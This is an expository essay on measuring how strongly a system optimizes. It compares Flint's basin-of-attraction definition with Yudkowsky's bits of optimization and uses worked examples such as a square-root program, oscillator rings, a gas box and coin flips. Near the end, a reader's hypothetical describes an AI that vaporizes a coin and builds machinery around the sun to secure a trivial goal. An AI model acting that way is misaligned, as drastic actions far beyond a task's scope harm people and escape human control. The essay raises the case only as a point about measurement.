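# Basin size and target size as measures of how strongly a system optimizes

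## What are a basin of attraction, a target set and a bit of optimization?

Basin size and target size describe systems that end up in the same few states from many different starting points. For example, a room with a thermostat settles at one temperature whether the day began cold or warm. The target is the set of states where the system ends up, and the basin is the set of starting points from which it reaches them. Writers on agency and artificial intelligence have taken the size of each as a sign of optimization, which here means roughly that a system moves toward some outcomes far more reliably than it would by chance. The two main proposals are essays on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, measured how small and improbable the outcome is, in bits, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Alex Flint looked at how many starting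 points and disturbances a system can have and still reach its target, in *The ground of optimization* (2020).

### A program that finds the square root of two

Flint's first worked example is a few lines of Python that perform gradient descent. The program stores one number, the current estimate x, which starts at 1.0. The function (x² − 2)² measures how wrong the estimate is, since it is zero when x² equals 2 and positive otherwise. At each step the program computes the slope of this function, 4x(x² − 2), and moves x downhill by a thousandth of the slope. At 1.0 the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. The loop ends once the slope is smaller than 10⁻⁸ in size.

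Suppose someone attaches a debugger to the running program and overwrites x with 9. The next step computes the slope at 9 and moves downhill from there. The run may take more or fewer steps, but if it has time to converge fully, the final answer is the same to the last digit. Most software would not recover from such a change. For example, a web server whose loop variable changes in the middle of a request will probably crash or return the wrong page. Flint regards the ability to recover from such changes as the distinguishing feature of optimizing systems.

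The example is small enough to carry all the vocabulary. The *state space* is the set of all configurations a system could be in. For the program the simplest choice is the number line, with one state for each value of x. (Flint prefers a much larger space, the physical configurations of all the atoms in the computer, so that the analysis covers the machine doing the work as well as the number it works on. The number line has the advantage that one can do arithmetic on it.) A fixed rule takes each state to the next one, and for this program the rule comes out as

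x → 1.008x − 0.004x³.

A state space with such a rule is a *dynamical system*, and the sequence of states from a given start is a *trajectory* (Alex Altair, *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, 2023). The trajectory from 1.0 begins 1, 1.004, 1.00798 and rises slowly to 1.41421356.

An *attractor* is a set of states that trajectories from the surrounding region approach and do not leave. The number √2 is an attractor containing a single state. The *target set* (T), which Flint calls the "target configuration set", is the set of states an observer takes the system to be heading for. Because the loop ends slightly before x reaches the exact root, the program's target set is in practice a small interval around √2, about 1.25 billionths wide.

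The *basin of attraction* (B) is the set of starting states from which the system reaches the target set. John Milnor's lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001) give an exact definition for a rule applied repeatedly. A starting state belongs to the basin of a set A if, for every neighborhood of A, the trajectory eventually enters that neighborhood and stays inside it.

How large is the program's basin? Flint writes that the first estimate can be any number whatsoever. That is too generous to the code as printed:

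- Starts between 0 and about 15.87 do reach √2.
- A start of exactly 0 stays put, because the slope there is zero, and small negative starts go to −√2, which also squares to 2.
- Between about 15.87 and 22.4 the first step overshoots zero, and the two roots divide the starts between them in narrowing bands. A start of 20 ends at −√2 and a start of 22 at √2.
- Past 22.4 in either direction, every step overshoots by more than the last and the estimate grows without limit.

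The rule is symmetric around zero, so for any pair x and −x inside that range, one goes to √2 and the other to −√2, except for a few points such as zero. The starting points that reach √2 therefore have a total length of about 22.4. This does not undermine Flint's general point, since he says that every basin is finite and that a system pushed outside its basin no longer evolves toward its old target.

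Calling a basin large or small requires a *reference measure*, a rule that assigns a size or probability to each set of states. On a line the obvious choice is length, but the whole line is infinitely long, so one has to pick a finite stretch of it. On the stretch from −1,000 to 1,000, the *basin fraction*, the share of the state space that lies in the basin, is 22.4 out of 2,000, or 1.1 percent. For the same program, it is 50 percent on the stretch from −22.4 to 22.4.

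### Flint's definition

Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve toward some configuration in a *target set* when it starts from any configuration in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*. The system must also keep tending toward the same target set despite *perturbations*, which are changes made to its state while it is running, such as overwriting the estimate.

A system that merely stays where it is does not qualify, because its basin is no larger than its target. The clause about perturbations excludes billiard balls bouncing around a table, which always come to rest somewhere, but come to rest somewhere else if a hand moves one of them mid-roll. It also excludes a satellite, which stays in its new orbit after a push. Flint contrasts these with a building crew sealed in a chamber with food, materials, a blueprint and a reason to work. If someone takes down a wall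 at night, the crew rebuilds it the next day, and the chamber still ends up containing the house in the blueprint.

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment, argues in a review printed beneath Flint's essay that the clause about perturbations is redundant, because the tendency continues as long as a perturbation leaves the system inside the basin. This holds for the square-root program, where overwriting x with 9 has the same effect as starting at 9. Kosoy adds that the definition without the clause is the standard notion of an attractor, a connection Flint acknowledges. If the objection is correct, surviving disturbances and having a large basin are the same property, at least for disturbances that the chosen state space can represent. Damage to the program's code is not a point on the number line, so a basin there doesn't account for it, though a basin in Flint's space of atoms would.

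Under this definition, a system either is an optimizing system or is not. Flint also allows for degrees, calling a system whose basin is "deep and wide" a *robust* optimizing system. He gives no formula for depth or width, but he describes *robustness* as the range of perturbations after which the system still reaches its target, which covers both how many dimensions it can be disturbed along and how far along each. The program is robust along one dimension, the estimate. A self-driving car may cope with being moved to another part of the road but fail if someone alters a few critical bits in its computer's memory. Flint treats more robust systems as stronger optimizers. A ball rolling into a valley can absorb a narrow set of perturbations, so it optimizes weakly, while a robot charged with getting the ball to the bottom can absorb a much wider set and optimizes more strongly. This makes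 the size of the basin a candidate measure of how strongly a system optimizes, as well as part of the definition.

He treats *retargetability*, or how small a change makes the system pursue a different target equally well, as a separate quantity. Altering a few memory cells will send a vase-carrying robot to a different spot in the room. In the square-root program, replacing the 2 in the slope formula with a 3 gives a program that finds √3. The width of the basin doesn't measure how easy such a switch is.

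### Yudkowsky's measure

Yudkowsky starts from the other end, with the outcome. The recipe appears first in his essay *Optimization* (2008) and again, with qualifications, in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It needs a ranking of states from worse to better, which he calls the preference ordering of the agent or process, and a measure on the state space. Take the outcome that actually occurred. Add up the measure of every state that ranks at least as high, the outcome included, and divide by the measure of the whole space. The result is the probability that a random draw would have done as well. Minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability is the number of *bits of optimization*:

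bits(x) = −log₂ ( μ{y : y is at least as good as x} / μ(S) )

Here S is the state space and μ the reference measure. Each additional bit halves the share of states that are good enough, so twenty bits correspond to about one state in a million. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, because these shares get extremely small. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which is made of something like 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms are a car of any kind.

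Altair works through a case with eight equally likely states in a strict order from worst to best.

| State | States at least as good | Share of the whole | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| Second best | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Third | 3 | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| Fourth | 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Fifth | 5 | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| Sixth | 6 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| Seventh | 7 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| Worst | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The best state scores 3 bits and the second best scores 2. Half of all random draws score at least 1 bit, so a score of one or two bits in a single trial is very weak evidence of optimization.

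The scores depend on the ranking as well as on the states. Altair's next example also has eight equally likely states, the results of three coin flips, but he ranks them by the number of heads. Three heads still scores 3 bits. Two heads scores only 1 bit, because four of the eight results have two or more heads.

Counting states gives each one the same probability, which is often the wrong baseline. Yudkowsky describes the quantity as the improbability of the event in the absence of optimization, and a natural reading is that the baseline should be what would have happened anyway. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott, 2023) makes this explicit with a *default distribution*, the probabilities of the outcomes if the supposed optimizer were absent or inactive. Two bits then means that the default probability of doing at least this well was one in four.

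We can score the square-root program the same way. We rank the states by how close they are to √2 and use length on the interval from −1,000 to 1,000 as the reference measure. The states at least as good as the program's final answer occupy a length of 1.25 billionths out of 2,000. That is about 40.5 bits, so picking one of them at random is roughly as unlikely as forty coins all landing heads.

The formula doesn't include the starting point. The estimate began at 1.0, which was already fairly close to the root and scores about 11 bits by the same ranking. Altair subtracts the earlier state's score from the later state's and calls the difference relative optimization, which is about 29 bits for this run. That figure describes only one trajectory, so it doesn't show what the program would have done from 9 or 30.

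### Two numbers for one program

Flint says his definition differs from Yudkowsky's in two ways. First, Yudkowsky assumes an agent or mind acting on some part of the world, whereas Flint considers the whole system and does not require that it split into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. Second, to distinguish optimization from its absence, Flint looks mainly at robustness, while Yudkowsky looks at the improbability of the final configuration. Kosoy adds in a review that improbability varies continuously, whereas a system either reaches a given target set or does not.

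The second of Flint's differences matters because the basin and the target set can change size independently, as two small edits to the square-root program show. The first edit ends the loop once the slope is below 0.01 instead of 10⁻⁸. The final answer is then good to about three decimal places, the sliver around √2 is a million times wider, and the score drops from 40.5 bits to 20.6. The basin is practically unchanged at 1.1 percent of the range from −1,000 to 1,000. The second edit restores the original stopping rule and makes each step a hundred times shorter. The program then overshoots much less, so the estimate diverges only from starts beyond about 224. The basin grows to 11 percent of the range, while the score stays at 40.5 bits.

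The program with shorter steps is the strongest optimizer of the three when measured by basin width, and the other two are tied. The sloppy program is far weaker than the other two when measured by bits, and those two are tied. The simplest way to combine both sizes into one score is the *log ratio*, log₂ of basin size over target size. A combined score is only useful if neither basin size nor target size is enough on its own to measure how strongly a system optimizes.

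## What does a wide basin show by itself?

A wide basin shows that a system is reliable. The basin fraction is the probability that the system reaches its target from a starting state drawn at random from the reference measure. Researchers who study power grids call this *basin stability* and read it as the probability that a grid returns to its normal operating state after a disturbance. A large disturbance can send the grid into another stable state instead, such as a blackout. *Ambient Forcing* (2022) explains that the exact shape of the basin around the operating state is very hard to calculate, so researchers estimate its volume from random trials.

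Reliability is a fair basis for ranking two systems if they share the same target, state space and reference measure. The original square-root program and the version with shorter steps meet this condition on the interval from −1,000 to 1,000, where the shorter steps give a basin ten times as large. Someone who had to start one of them from an unknown point in that interval, and cared only about getting the right answer, should choose the version with shorter steps.

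The comparison breaks down if any of these conditions changes:

- **The measure.** If the start always lies between −10 and 10, both programs reach √2 from every positive start and from no negative one. They tie at 50 percent.
- **The state space.** Some grid studies disturb only one node, such as a single power station, and leave the rest at the operating point. A grid that nearly always recovers from that may still fail when a storm hits twenty nodes, so its single-node score is not comparable with another grid's score for disturbances everywhere.
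- **The target.** If we count −√2 as a correct answer too, the original program's basin doubles to 2.2 percent of the stretch, although nobody has touched the code.

### Volume and distance to the edge

The volume of a basin also differs from robustness, which *The ground of optimization* describes as the range of disturbances that a system can absorb. The nearest edge of the square-root program's basin is at zero, 1.41 below the target, so subtracting 1.5 from the finished estimate sends the program to −√2 instead. The shorter steps enlarge the basin, but only far from the target. The edge at zero doesn't move, so subtracting 1.5 still sends the program to −√2.

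Researchers who measure the resilience of physical and ecological systems distinguish these quantities. *Resilience of dynamical systems* (2021) lists the width of a basin and the distance to its edge separately from its volume. *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (2015) defines a system's stability threshold as the shortest distance from the attractor to the border of its basin. A push smaller than the threshold cannot move a settled system out of the basin, but a larger one can if its direction carries the system across the border. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (2025) calls this distance the *minimal critical shock* and counts only disturbances that could occur, so the value is infinite if all of them lead back to the attractor.

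Flint's example of a ball and a robot shows how much different measures of a basin's width can differ. The robot can get the ball past a barrier that would stop the ball alone. But Flint points out that the robot also adds many ways for a microscopic change to break the system, since flipping a single bit in its memory may disable it. Few microscopic changes would stop a ball from rolling downhill. In the space of all atomic configurations, adding the robot therefore moves the edge of the basin outward in some directions and extremely close in others. Flint ranks the robot higher, so he can't be using the shortest distance to the edge, which is greater for the ball alone.

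### A ring of 83 oscillators

On a line, a wide basin at least gives most of its points some room. In systems with many dimensions this often fails. The clearest evidence comes from Zhang and Strogatz (2021), in *Basins with Tentacles*, who studied a ring of identical oscillators. Each oscillator is like the hand of a clock, and its state is an angle, called its phase. Each one adjusts its phase toward those of its two neighbors:

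dθᵢ/dt = sin(θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ) + sin(θᵢ₋₁ − θᵢ).

This is a version of the Kuramoto model, a standard model of synchronization. The formula leaves out the steady rotation that all the oscillators share. A state of the 83 oscillators is a list of 83 angles, so the state space has 83 dimensions.

The ring can settle into full synchrony, where all the hands point the same way. It can also settle into a *twisted state*, where each hand is ahead of the last by the same amount and the differences add up to q full turns around the ring. The number q is the *winding number*, and full synchrony is the case q = 0. Twisted states are stable when the absolute value of q is less than a quarter of the number of oscillators. For 83 oscillators, q can run from −20 to 20, which gives 41 attractors.

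Two earlier groups had measured the basins of such rings and disagreed about their sizes. Wiley, Strogatz and Girvan drew starting states at random from the whole space, counted how many reached each attractor, and found that basin size falls off as e^(−kq²), where k is a constant. Delabays, Tyloo and Jacquod instead calculated that the distance from each twisted state to the nearest saddle point on the edge of its basin is proportional to 1 − 4|q|/n for n oscillators. They then treated the basin as an n-dimensional cube of about that width, whose volume is proportional to (1 − 4|q|/n)ⁿ. In a large ring, this approaches e^(−4|q|).

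Zhang and Strogatz made both kinds of measurement on the same ring of 83. They drew up to ten million random starts and recorded which attractor each one reached and how far from it the start was. They also started at each attractor they examined and pushed the system in 1,000 random directions, going a little farther each time until it failed to return. The two sets of distances had essentially no overlap, with nearly all the random starts that reached an attractor lying farther from it than the point where a push first left the basin.

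Together, cubes of the widths estimated from the pushes would hold at most about 10⁻³⁴ of the state space for all 41 attractors. The fraction is so small because a cube that spans 39 percent of the range in each of 83 directions fills only 0.39⁸³, or about 10⁻³⁴, of the space. The rest of each basin lies outside its cube, in long thin arms that wind between the arms of the other basins. Zhang and Strogatz compare the basin to an octopus, with a compact head around the attractor and nearly all of its volume in the tentacles. The random counts were accurate measures of basin size because they included this volume outside the cubes.

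They tested this picture by making the pushes much larger. The probability of returning leveled off above zero once the random changes to each phase ranged over 80 percent or more of the circle. If the basins were cubes, a system pushed that far outside would never return. They also followed 100 directions outward from full synchrony. All of them left the basin at some point, and many entered it again farther out.

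Zhang and Strogatz also give a simple reason to expect tentacles elsewhere. Suppose the state space has width L in each of n directions and every basin fits inside a cube of width ℓ < L. Filling the space then takes at least (L/ℓ)ⁿ basins. Even if each cube spanned nine tenths of the range, filling 83 dimensions would take at least about 6,300 basins, but the ring has only 41 attractors. At least some of its basins must therefore stretch across nearly the whole space. The argument does not prove that they do so in thin arms, since a system with only one attractor has a single basin that fills the whole space. Zhang and Strogatz predict that tentacles are typical when there are many dimensions and a modest number of attractors, and they cite simulations of packed spheres and neuronal circuits that show similar shapes. In the Santa Fe Institute's *When is a basin of attraction like an octopus?*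 (2021), Zhang names the power grid as a practical case.

Groisman (2026), in *The tentacles landscape*, proves much of this picture for a slightly different ring, in which the pull between neighbors keeps growing until they are half a turn apart, instead of weakening after a quarter turn as in the original. As a result, the winding number stays fixed throughout a run, except for a set of starts with zero volume. The basin of a twisted state is then the set of starts with the same winding number, and the system is on an edge whenever two neighbors are exactly half a turn apart. Whether the full geometric result also holds for the original ring is still open.

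The proof shows why a large basin can be close to its own edge almost everywhere: any pair of neighbors can take the state across the edge. In a random state, a given pair has a δ/π chance of being within δ radians of half a turn apart. With 83 oscillators and a δ of 0.1, about 2.6 pairs are that close on average, and about 93 percent of random states have at least one. Moving a single oscillator by 0.1 radians, which is less than six degrees, is usually enough to put such a state in another basin. On the straight path from a low-q attractor to a random state, a ring of n oscillators crosses an edge about n/4 times, or roughly 21 times when n is 83.

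No single number can describe the width of the basin of full synchrony in a ring of oscillators. The shortest way out of the basin is to turn two neighboring oscillators a quarter turn each in opposite directions, a straight-line distance of 2.22 in the state space. That distance is the same however many oscillators the ring has, but the share of random starts that reach full synchrony shrinks as the ring grows. By Groisman's formula for large rings, it is about 14 percent in a ring of 100 and only 1.4 percent in a ring of 10,000. In the larger ring, a push in a typical direction first leaves the basin at a distance of about 52, and a typical random start lies about 181 from full synchrony.

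Tchinda Djeudjo, O'Keeffe and Carletti (2026), in *Rare but stable*, directly tested how fragile the tentacles are. In the original kind of ring, they took states that were far from a given twisted state but still returned to it, and gave each a second, small kick. About half ended up at a different winding number, while states near the attractor recovered.

They mainly studied the opposite case, a state that tolerates disturbances but has almost no basin. Their system was made of *swarmalators*, which are oscillators that also move, so each has a position on a circle as well as a phase. The model has many orderly patterns that never appeared in a million random starts. Yet when the researchers started the system in one of these patterns and randomly disturbed every position and phase, the pattern survived disturbances up to a definite size. For a pattern in which the phase winds around twice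 as the position goes around once, that size is about 0.2 radians per coordinate, or 12 degrees. The researchers counted a pattern as surviving if a measure of its order stayed above roughly 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, although most disturbances moved the system to a nearby state and were not undone. Even so, someone who looked only at the basin fraction, which is practically zero, would wrongly conclude that any small disturbance destroys these patterns.

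### Is Flint's clause about perturbations redundant?

Kosoy objected that the clause is redundant as long as a perturbation leaves the system inside the basin, and the ring does not refute this objection.

The ring shows how much depends on staying inside the basin. A ring of 100 oscillators reaches full synchrony from about one random start in seven, which is a good share for a space with 100 dimensions, but most of those starts are a few degrees away from ones that fail. If Flint's clause covers only perturbations that don't push the system out of its basin, Kosoy is right that the clause adds nothing. If it requires the system to survive a definite range of perturbations at any point during the run, it adds a requirement that many starts in the ring's basins would not meet. The second reading better fits Flint's reference to the magnitude of perturbation a system can absorb.

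In an extreme case, called a *riddled* basin, every neighborhood of every point in the basin also contains starting points that lead somewhere else. Such a basin can have a large volume even though an arbitrarily small push can move the system out of it. Schultz (2016) found in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* that random trials still give a meaningful estimate of basin stability when the basin's edge is fractal, but that the method reaches its limits with riddled basins.

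Timing also matters. The ring is most fragile at the start of a run, when it may be out in a tentacle, and sturdier once it has settled into the head. Flint refers to perturbations in the plural, and a second one may come before the system has recovered from the first. According to *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017), basin stability predicts whether a system stays in its basin only if the time between large kicks is longer than the "independence time", which is how long the effects of the last kick take to fade. The chances of surviving each kick can then be multiplied, so a system that returns after 99 percent of kicks has about a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred of them. If the kicks are closer together than the independence time, the second one hits while the system is still away from its attractor, and the 99 percent no longer applies.

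So the objection is a valid point about the definition, but it doesn't make basin volume a measure of robustness. Robustness also depends on the size, direction and frequency of the disturbances.

### Targets as large as their basins

A basin that is wide and safe everywhere may still show nothing about optimization, because the target may be just as large. Daniel Filan, an AI researcher, raised the example of a bottle cap, which keeps the water molecules in the bottle. The arrangements with all the molecules inside are a small share of all possible arrangements, so some definitions would call the cap an optimizer, which Filan considered absurd.

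Flint gives two reasons for not counting the capped bottle as an optimizing system. Its basin and target are the same set, so it merely stays where it is, and if someone moves a molecule outside, nothing tends to bring it back. He notes that the second reason restates the first. If stray molecules did tend to return, the basin would be larger than the target. The capped bottle is perfectly reliable from every start in its basin, so unreliability can't be what disqualifies it.

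By the second law of thermodynamics, the universe as a whole evolves toward maximum entropy, a state in which matter and energy are spread almost evenly. One could take all possible configurations as the basin, which makes it as wide as possible, and the maximum-entropy configurations as the target. Flint does not count this as an optimizing system either, because nearly every possible configuration is already at or close to maximum entropy. Only rare configurations, which contain things like stars and galaxies, are outside the target. He adds that it might be more accurate to call the universe an extremely weak optimizing system. On this second view, optimization is a matter of degree, and the universe optimizes weakly because its target is so large, even though its basin could not be wider.

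Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar ran into the same problem when they tried to formalize Flint's ideas in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Krakovna and Kumar call any arrangement of cells a *pattern*, the rest of the board its *context*, and a set of boards a *property*. A pattern is robust for a property within a set of contexts if, when the pattern is placed in any of those contexts, the board eventually has the property. The basin of attraction is the largest such set of contexts.

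Their example of a genuine optimizing system is an *eater*, a small pattern that can absorb gliders, which are groups of cells that travel across the board. If a glider arrives on the right path, the eater destroys it and ends up alone on the board again. But any pattern gets a perfect score under their definition if the property is the set of all boards that one can make by placing that pattern in some context. Every context then satisfies the property at the start, before the rules have changed any cells, so the basin contains every context even though the pattern has done nothing. They therefore treat optimization as having two axes. A system looks more like an optimizer if it works in a larger set of contexts, and also if its property is more restrictive. They leave open how to measure either size.

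An early version of their post also listed death as an optimizing system, with the empty board as its counterpart in the Game of Life. A reader named Harris questioned this in the comments, arguing that there are too many ways to be dead, just as there are too many ways to have high entropy, so either target takes up a large part of its own basin. Kumar agreed about death in the everyday sense but said that they had meant something narrower. Their target was a single state, the empty board, and the basin was every board with no group of more than three live cells. (The limit should be two, because three live cells in a row form a pattern that flips back and forth forever.) Harris accepted that the empty board was an optimizing system in this sense.

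Krakovna and Kumar then withdrew the example for a different reason. Scattered cells that are about to die on an empty board would also die in the empty areas around any other finite pattern. If their dying makes the empty board an optimizing system, every finite pattern is one too, which Krakovna and Kumar found uninteresting. Harris was willing to accept that conclusion. He compared it to two planets that collide many light-years from Earth whatever people here are doing. The collision is a robust outcome, and it is dull only because it is independent of everything else.

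Harris's first objection is about the size of the target, and shrinking the target to one board resolves it. The later objection still applies to a target that small. The rules of the game clear away the stray cells wherever they are, so this part of the basin is not evidence of anything particular about the pattern next to them. The rules alone can produce wide basins, including in systems that nobody designed.

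### One hundred molecules in a box

A box of gas shows how much the size of the target matters. Suppose the box holds 100 molecules, each in either the left or right half. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰, and the reference measure counts each equally.

Suppose the target is any arrangement with between 40 and 60 of a gas's 100 molecules on the left. The molecules wander at random, so the gas soon spreads out and reaches the target from any start, even one with all 100 on the left. The basin is therefore the entire state space. But about 96.5 percent of all arrangements are already in the target, so only about 3.5 percent of starts lie outside it. By Yudkowsky's formula, reaching the target counts as −log₂ 0.965, or about 0.05 bits, of optimization. The gas also doesn't stay in the target permanently, and spends about 3.5 percent of the time outside it.

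The score rises quickly as the target shrinks:

| Molecules on the left | Share of arrangements | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Between 40 and 60 | 96.5% | 0.05 |
| Exactly 50 | 8.0% | 3.65 |
| At least 60 | 2.8% | 5.1 |
| At least 75 | 1 in 3.5 million | 21.8 |
| All 100 | 1 in 1.27 × 10³⁰ | 100 |

In a larger box, the first target rules out an even smaller share of the possible arrangements. With 10,000 molecules, fewer than one arrangement in 10⁸⁰ has less than 40 percent or more than 60 percent of them on the left, so the score is effectively zero. Flint's universe is the same case on a larger scale.

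Suppose a piston slides in from the right and stops at the middle of the box. It pushes all 100 molecules into the left half, whatever their starting arrangement, so its basin fraction is 100 percent, the same as for the gas without a piston. The piston leaves only one possible final arrangement, while the gas without it can end up in any of 1.2 × 10³⁰.

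## What does a small target show by itself?

A small target does not by itself rule out chance. The piston's result scores 100 bits, but the gas without the piston can also score 100 bits if an observer names whatever exact arrangement it is in as the target.

### Functional information

Biologists have a measure of rarity that is nearly the same as Yudkowsky's bits. Jack Szostak, who studies RNA, introduced it in 2003 as *functional information*, and he and his coauthors worked it out further in Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*. They start with all the configurations a system could have, such as every RNA strand of a given length, and ask how well each one performs some function x. If F(Eₓ) is the share of configurations that perform it to degree Eₓ or better, the functional information is

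I(Eₓ) = −log₂ F(Eₓ).

Hazen and colleagues give the example of a house on fire at the corner of Main Street and Maple Street, where someone has ten letters in which to tell the fire department. FIREONMAIN and MAPLENMAIN would probably both work. Allowing for spelling mistakes, they estimate that about 1,000 strings would bring a quick response to roughly the right place. There are 26¹⁰, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁴, strings of ten letters, so a working message has about 37 bits of functional information. If only one string worked, the figure would be 47 bits, the most that ten letters allow.

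The same formula applies to *aptamers*, RNA strands that fold into a shape that binds a particular molecule. For aptamers that bind GTP, a small molecule found in living cells, binding ten times as strongly requires about 10 more bits, which means that strands that good are about 1,000 times rarer.

These figures show how rare an ability is but don't show how a strand came to have it. The review *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* makes this distinction in reply to an argument for intelligent design. It accepts that functional sequences are rare and that their existence needs explaining, but it considers the chemistry that came before life as the explanation.

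Functional information is defined only for a stated function. An RNA strand that speeds up one reaction may score highly for that reaction and zero for most others. But almost anything can serve as the function. Hazen and colleagues score strings of 100 digits by how many 1s they contain. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* allows functions as general as stability, so one could rank patterns of sand dunes by how strong a disturbance they can survive.

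This freedom does little harm in the laboratory, because researchers decide what the RNA should bind before they test any strands. The score becomes worthless if someone reads a strand's sequence and then declares that its function is to have that sequence.

### Targets chosen afterwards

Suppose someone flips a fair coin twenty times and gets HTTHTHHHTHTTTHHTHTTH. The chance of getting exactly this sequence was one in 1,048,576, so an observer who makes it the target after seeing the result can report 20 bits of optimization. The observer could have reported the same score for any other sequence. In a continuous system, a single point usually has probability zero, so making the observed point the target gives an infinite score.

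For any trajectory, one can claim that the system was optimizing for exactly the outcome that occurred. Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, lists this among the difficult cases in *Defining optimization*. The group compares it to the familiar problem that any series of choices maximizes some utility function (a numerical score for outcomes). It doesn't think the problem seriously threatens the definitions, but says a good definition must clear it up.

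Altair's framework takes the ranking of states as an input and allows any ranking, because someone could write a program to pursue it. He therefore can't solve the problem by banning strange targets. In *Draft: Detecting optimization*, he instead uses Bayes' theorem to compare two explanations of the outcome. The odds between them after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other.

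Suppose one coin in 10,000 is rigged to give a fixed sequence of results, and a coin lands heads twenty times in a row. If every rigged coin always lands heads, a rigged coin is certain to produce this result, while a fair coin has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of producing it. The twenty heads therefore raise the odds that the coin is rigged from about 1:10,000 to about 105:1.

For the mixed sequence above, the rival explanation is a coin rigged to produce exactly that sequence, which would also make the evidence certain. But a coin could be rigged to produce any of 1,048,576 sequences, and if all are equally likely, the probability of this particular coin is the original 1 in 10,000 divided by 1,048,576. Multiplying by 1,048,576 for the evidence cancels that division, so the odds in favor of rigging end up where they began. Altair applies the same reasoning to optimization. A mechanism that aims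 at some random-looking state is possible, but it was so improbable beforehand that reaching the state is no evidence for it.

This reply needs an estimate of what an optimizer would do, which the number of bits alone doesn't provide. A reader made this point in the discussion of *Measuring Optimization Power*. If every optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against optimization, even though an outcome at least that good would happen by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

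### Charging for the description

To decide which targets were plausible beforehand, Altair uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A short program can print twenty heads, but for most mixed sequences, the shortest program has to contain the sequence itself. Altair proposes treating every program as a possible explanation and giving longer programs less probability. This also covers patterns people would miss at first sight, such as flips that match the binary digits of pi.

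One can turn this into a charge on the target:

net bits = −log₂(share of the space in the target) − (bits needed to describe the target).

Any specific sequence of twenty fair coin flips has a probability of 1 in 2^20, which corresponds to 20 bits. To account for how simple the target is, we can subtract the number of bits needed to describe it. In a code where "all heads" takes 6 bits, twenty heads has 14 bits left. A mixed sequence that takes about 20 bits to describe has about zero left.

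Subtracting the length of a target's description from its score in bits works even if the observer picks the target after seeing the outcome. Suppose that no description in the code is the beginning of another. Then the values of 2^(−L), summed over all descriptions, come to at most 1, where L is a description's length in bits. A target with a description of length L has at least c bits left after the subtraction only if it covers at most 2^(−L−c) of the space. Together, such targets cover at most 2^(−c) of the space, so the chance that a random outcome lands in any target with ten or more bits left is at most 1 in 1,024.

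Yudkowsky had suggested a similar remedy in *Measuring Optimization Power*, where he asked how anyone could know that a mind had not wanted some random-looking string of thirty coin flips. His answer is that stating what the mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the description of what happens by more than the length of the statement. He also requires that no better explanation be available. If a coin always lands heads, it's enough to say so, without adding that the coin wants to. Describing a system as an optimizer is useful when people can predict a narrow final outcome but not the steps that lead to it after a disturbance.

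The charge has several limits:

- **It depends on the language.** A programming language could have a one-symbol command that prints the mixed sequence above, which would make that sequence simpler than twenty heads. Changing from one general-purpose language to another alters each length by no more than the length of a translator between them. For a long sequence this hardly matters, but a translator is usually much longer than twenty bits.
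- **Nobody can always compute it.** No program finds the shortest description of every object. Someone who doesn't recognize the digits of pi will charge too much for them.
- **The theory is unfinished.** Altair's draft has only a placeholder where he meant to argue that Kolmogorov complexity covers every computable target. In a comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he suggested that a system is objectively being optimized if the complexity of its state is falling, and gave an ice cube as an example of a state simpler than the same amount of liquid water. He added that he was still working through the mathematics.
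- **It doesn't stop an observer from padding the state space.** Another reader there imagined adding a huge number of outcomes in which the laws of physics break, and ranking them all below the outcome in which the laws hold. "The laws hold" is a short description, so every ordinary event would keep an enormous score. A default distribution prevents this by giving the added outcomes almost no probability.

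Even a target that is both rare and simple may be easy to reach. In the discussion of *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader named Toby compared two tasks that each require ten million bits of output. In the first, all the bits must be the same, so only two outputs qualify and the task scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the output must be a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Vastly more outputs qualify, so this task scores lower, but it seems much harder. Penalizing targets for the length of their description makes the mismatch worse, because "all the same" is much shorter than a description of what makes a song pleasant.

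Yudkowsky replied that the repeated bits seem easy only because people find a short program for them without noticing any effort. They would be the harder task for someone who could only try random outputs and learn whether each one passed. This is a fair defense of the measure, but in making it he concedes that the measure describes the outcome and not the ability of whatever produced it. A large target can mislead in the same way. Another reader imagined an AI whose only goal is that a coin not land heads on its next flip. The AI might vaporize the coin and build machinery around the sun to make certain, but it would score only about one bit.

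### Many starts instead of one

The description penalty compares one outcome with the alternatives. A basin provides a different check because it includes what the system would have done from other starting points.

A machine takes a row of twenty coins and turns over every second one. An observer who names the resulting sequence as the target can claim 20 bits, as before. But each starting row leads to a different final row, so only one of the 1,048,576 possible starts leads to this target. The basin and the target each contain one state, so their ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. The result is the same for any final row the observer picks, because with this machine the basin is always the same size as the target.

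A different machine might always leave the coins as HTTHTHHHTHTTTHHTHTTH, whatever row it receives. The target is still one state, but the basin contains all 1,048,576. After a single run, subtracting the description length would reduce this machine's score to zero, because the sequence takes 20 bits to describe and its improbability is also worth 20 bits. But if five runs from random starts all end in this sequence, they are worth 100 bits, and the observer subtracts the 20-bit description only once, leaving 80.

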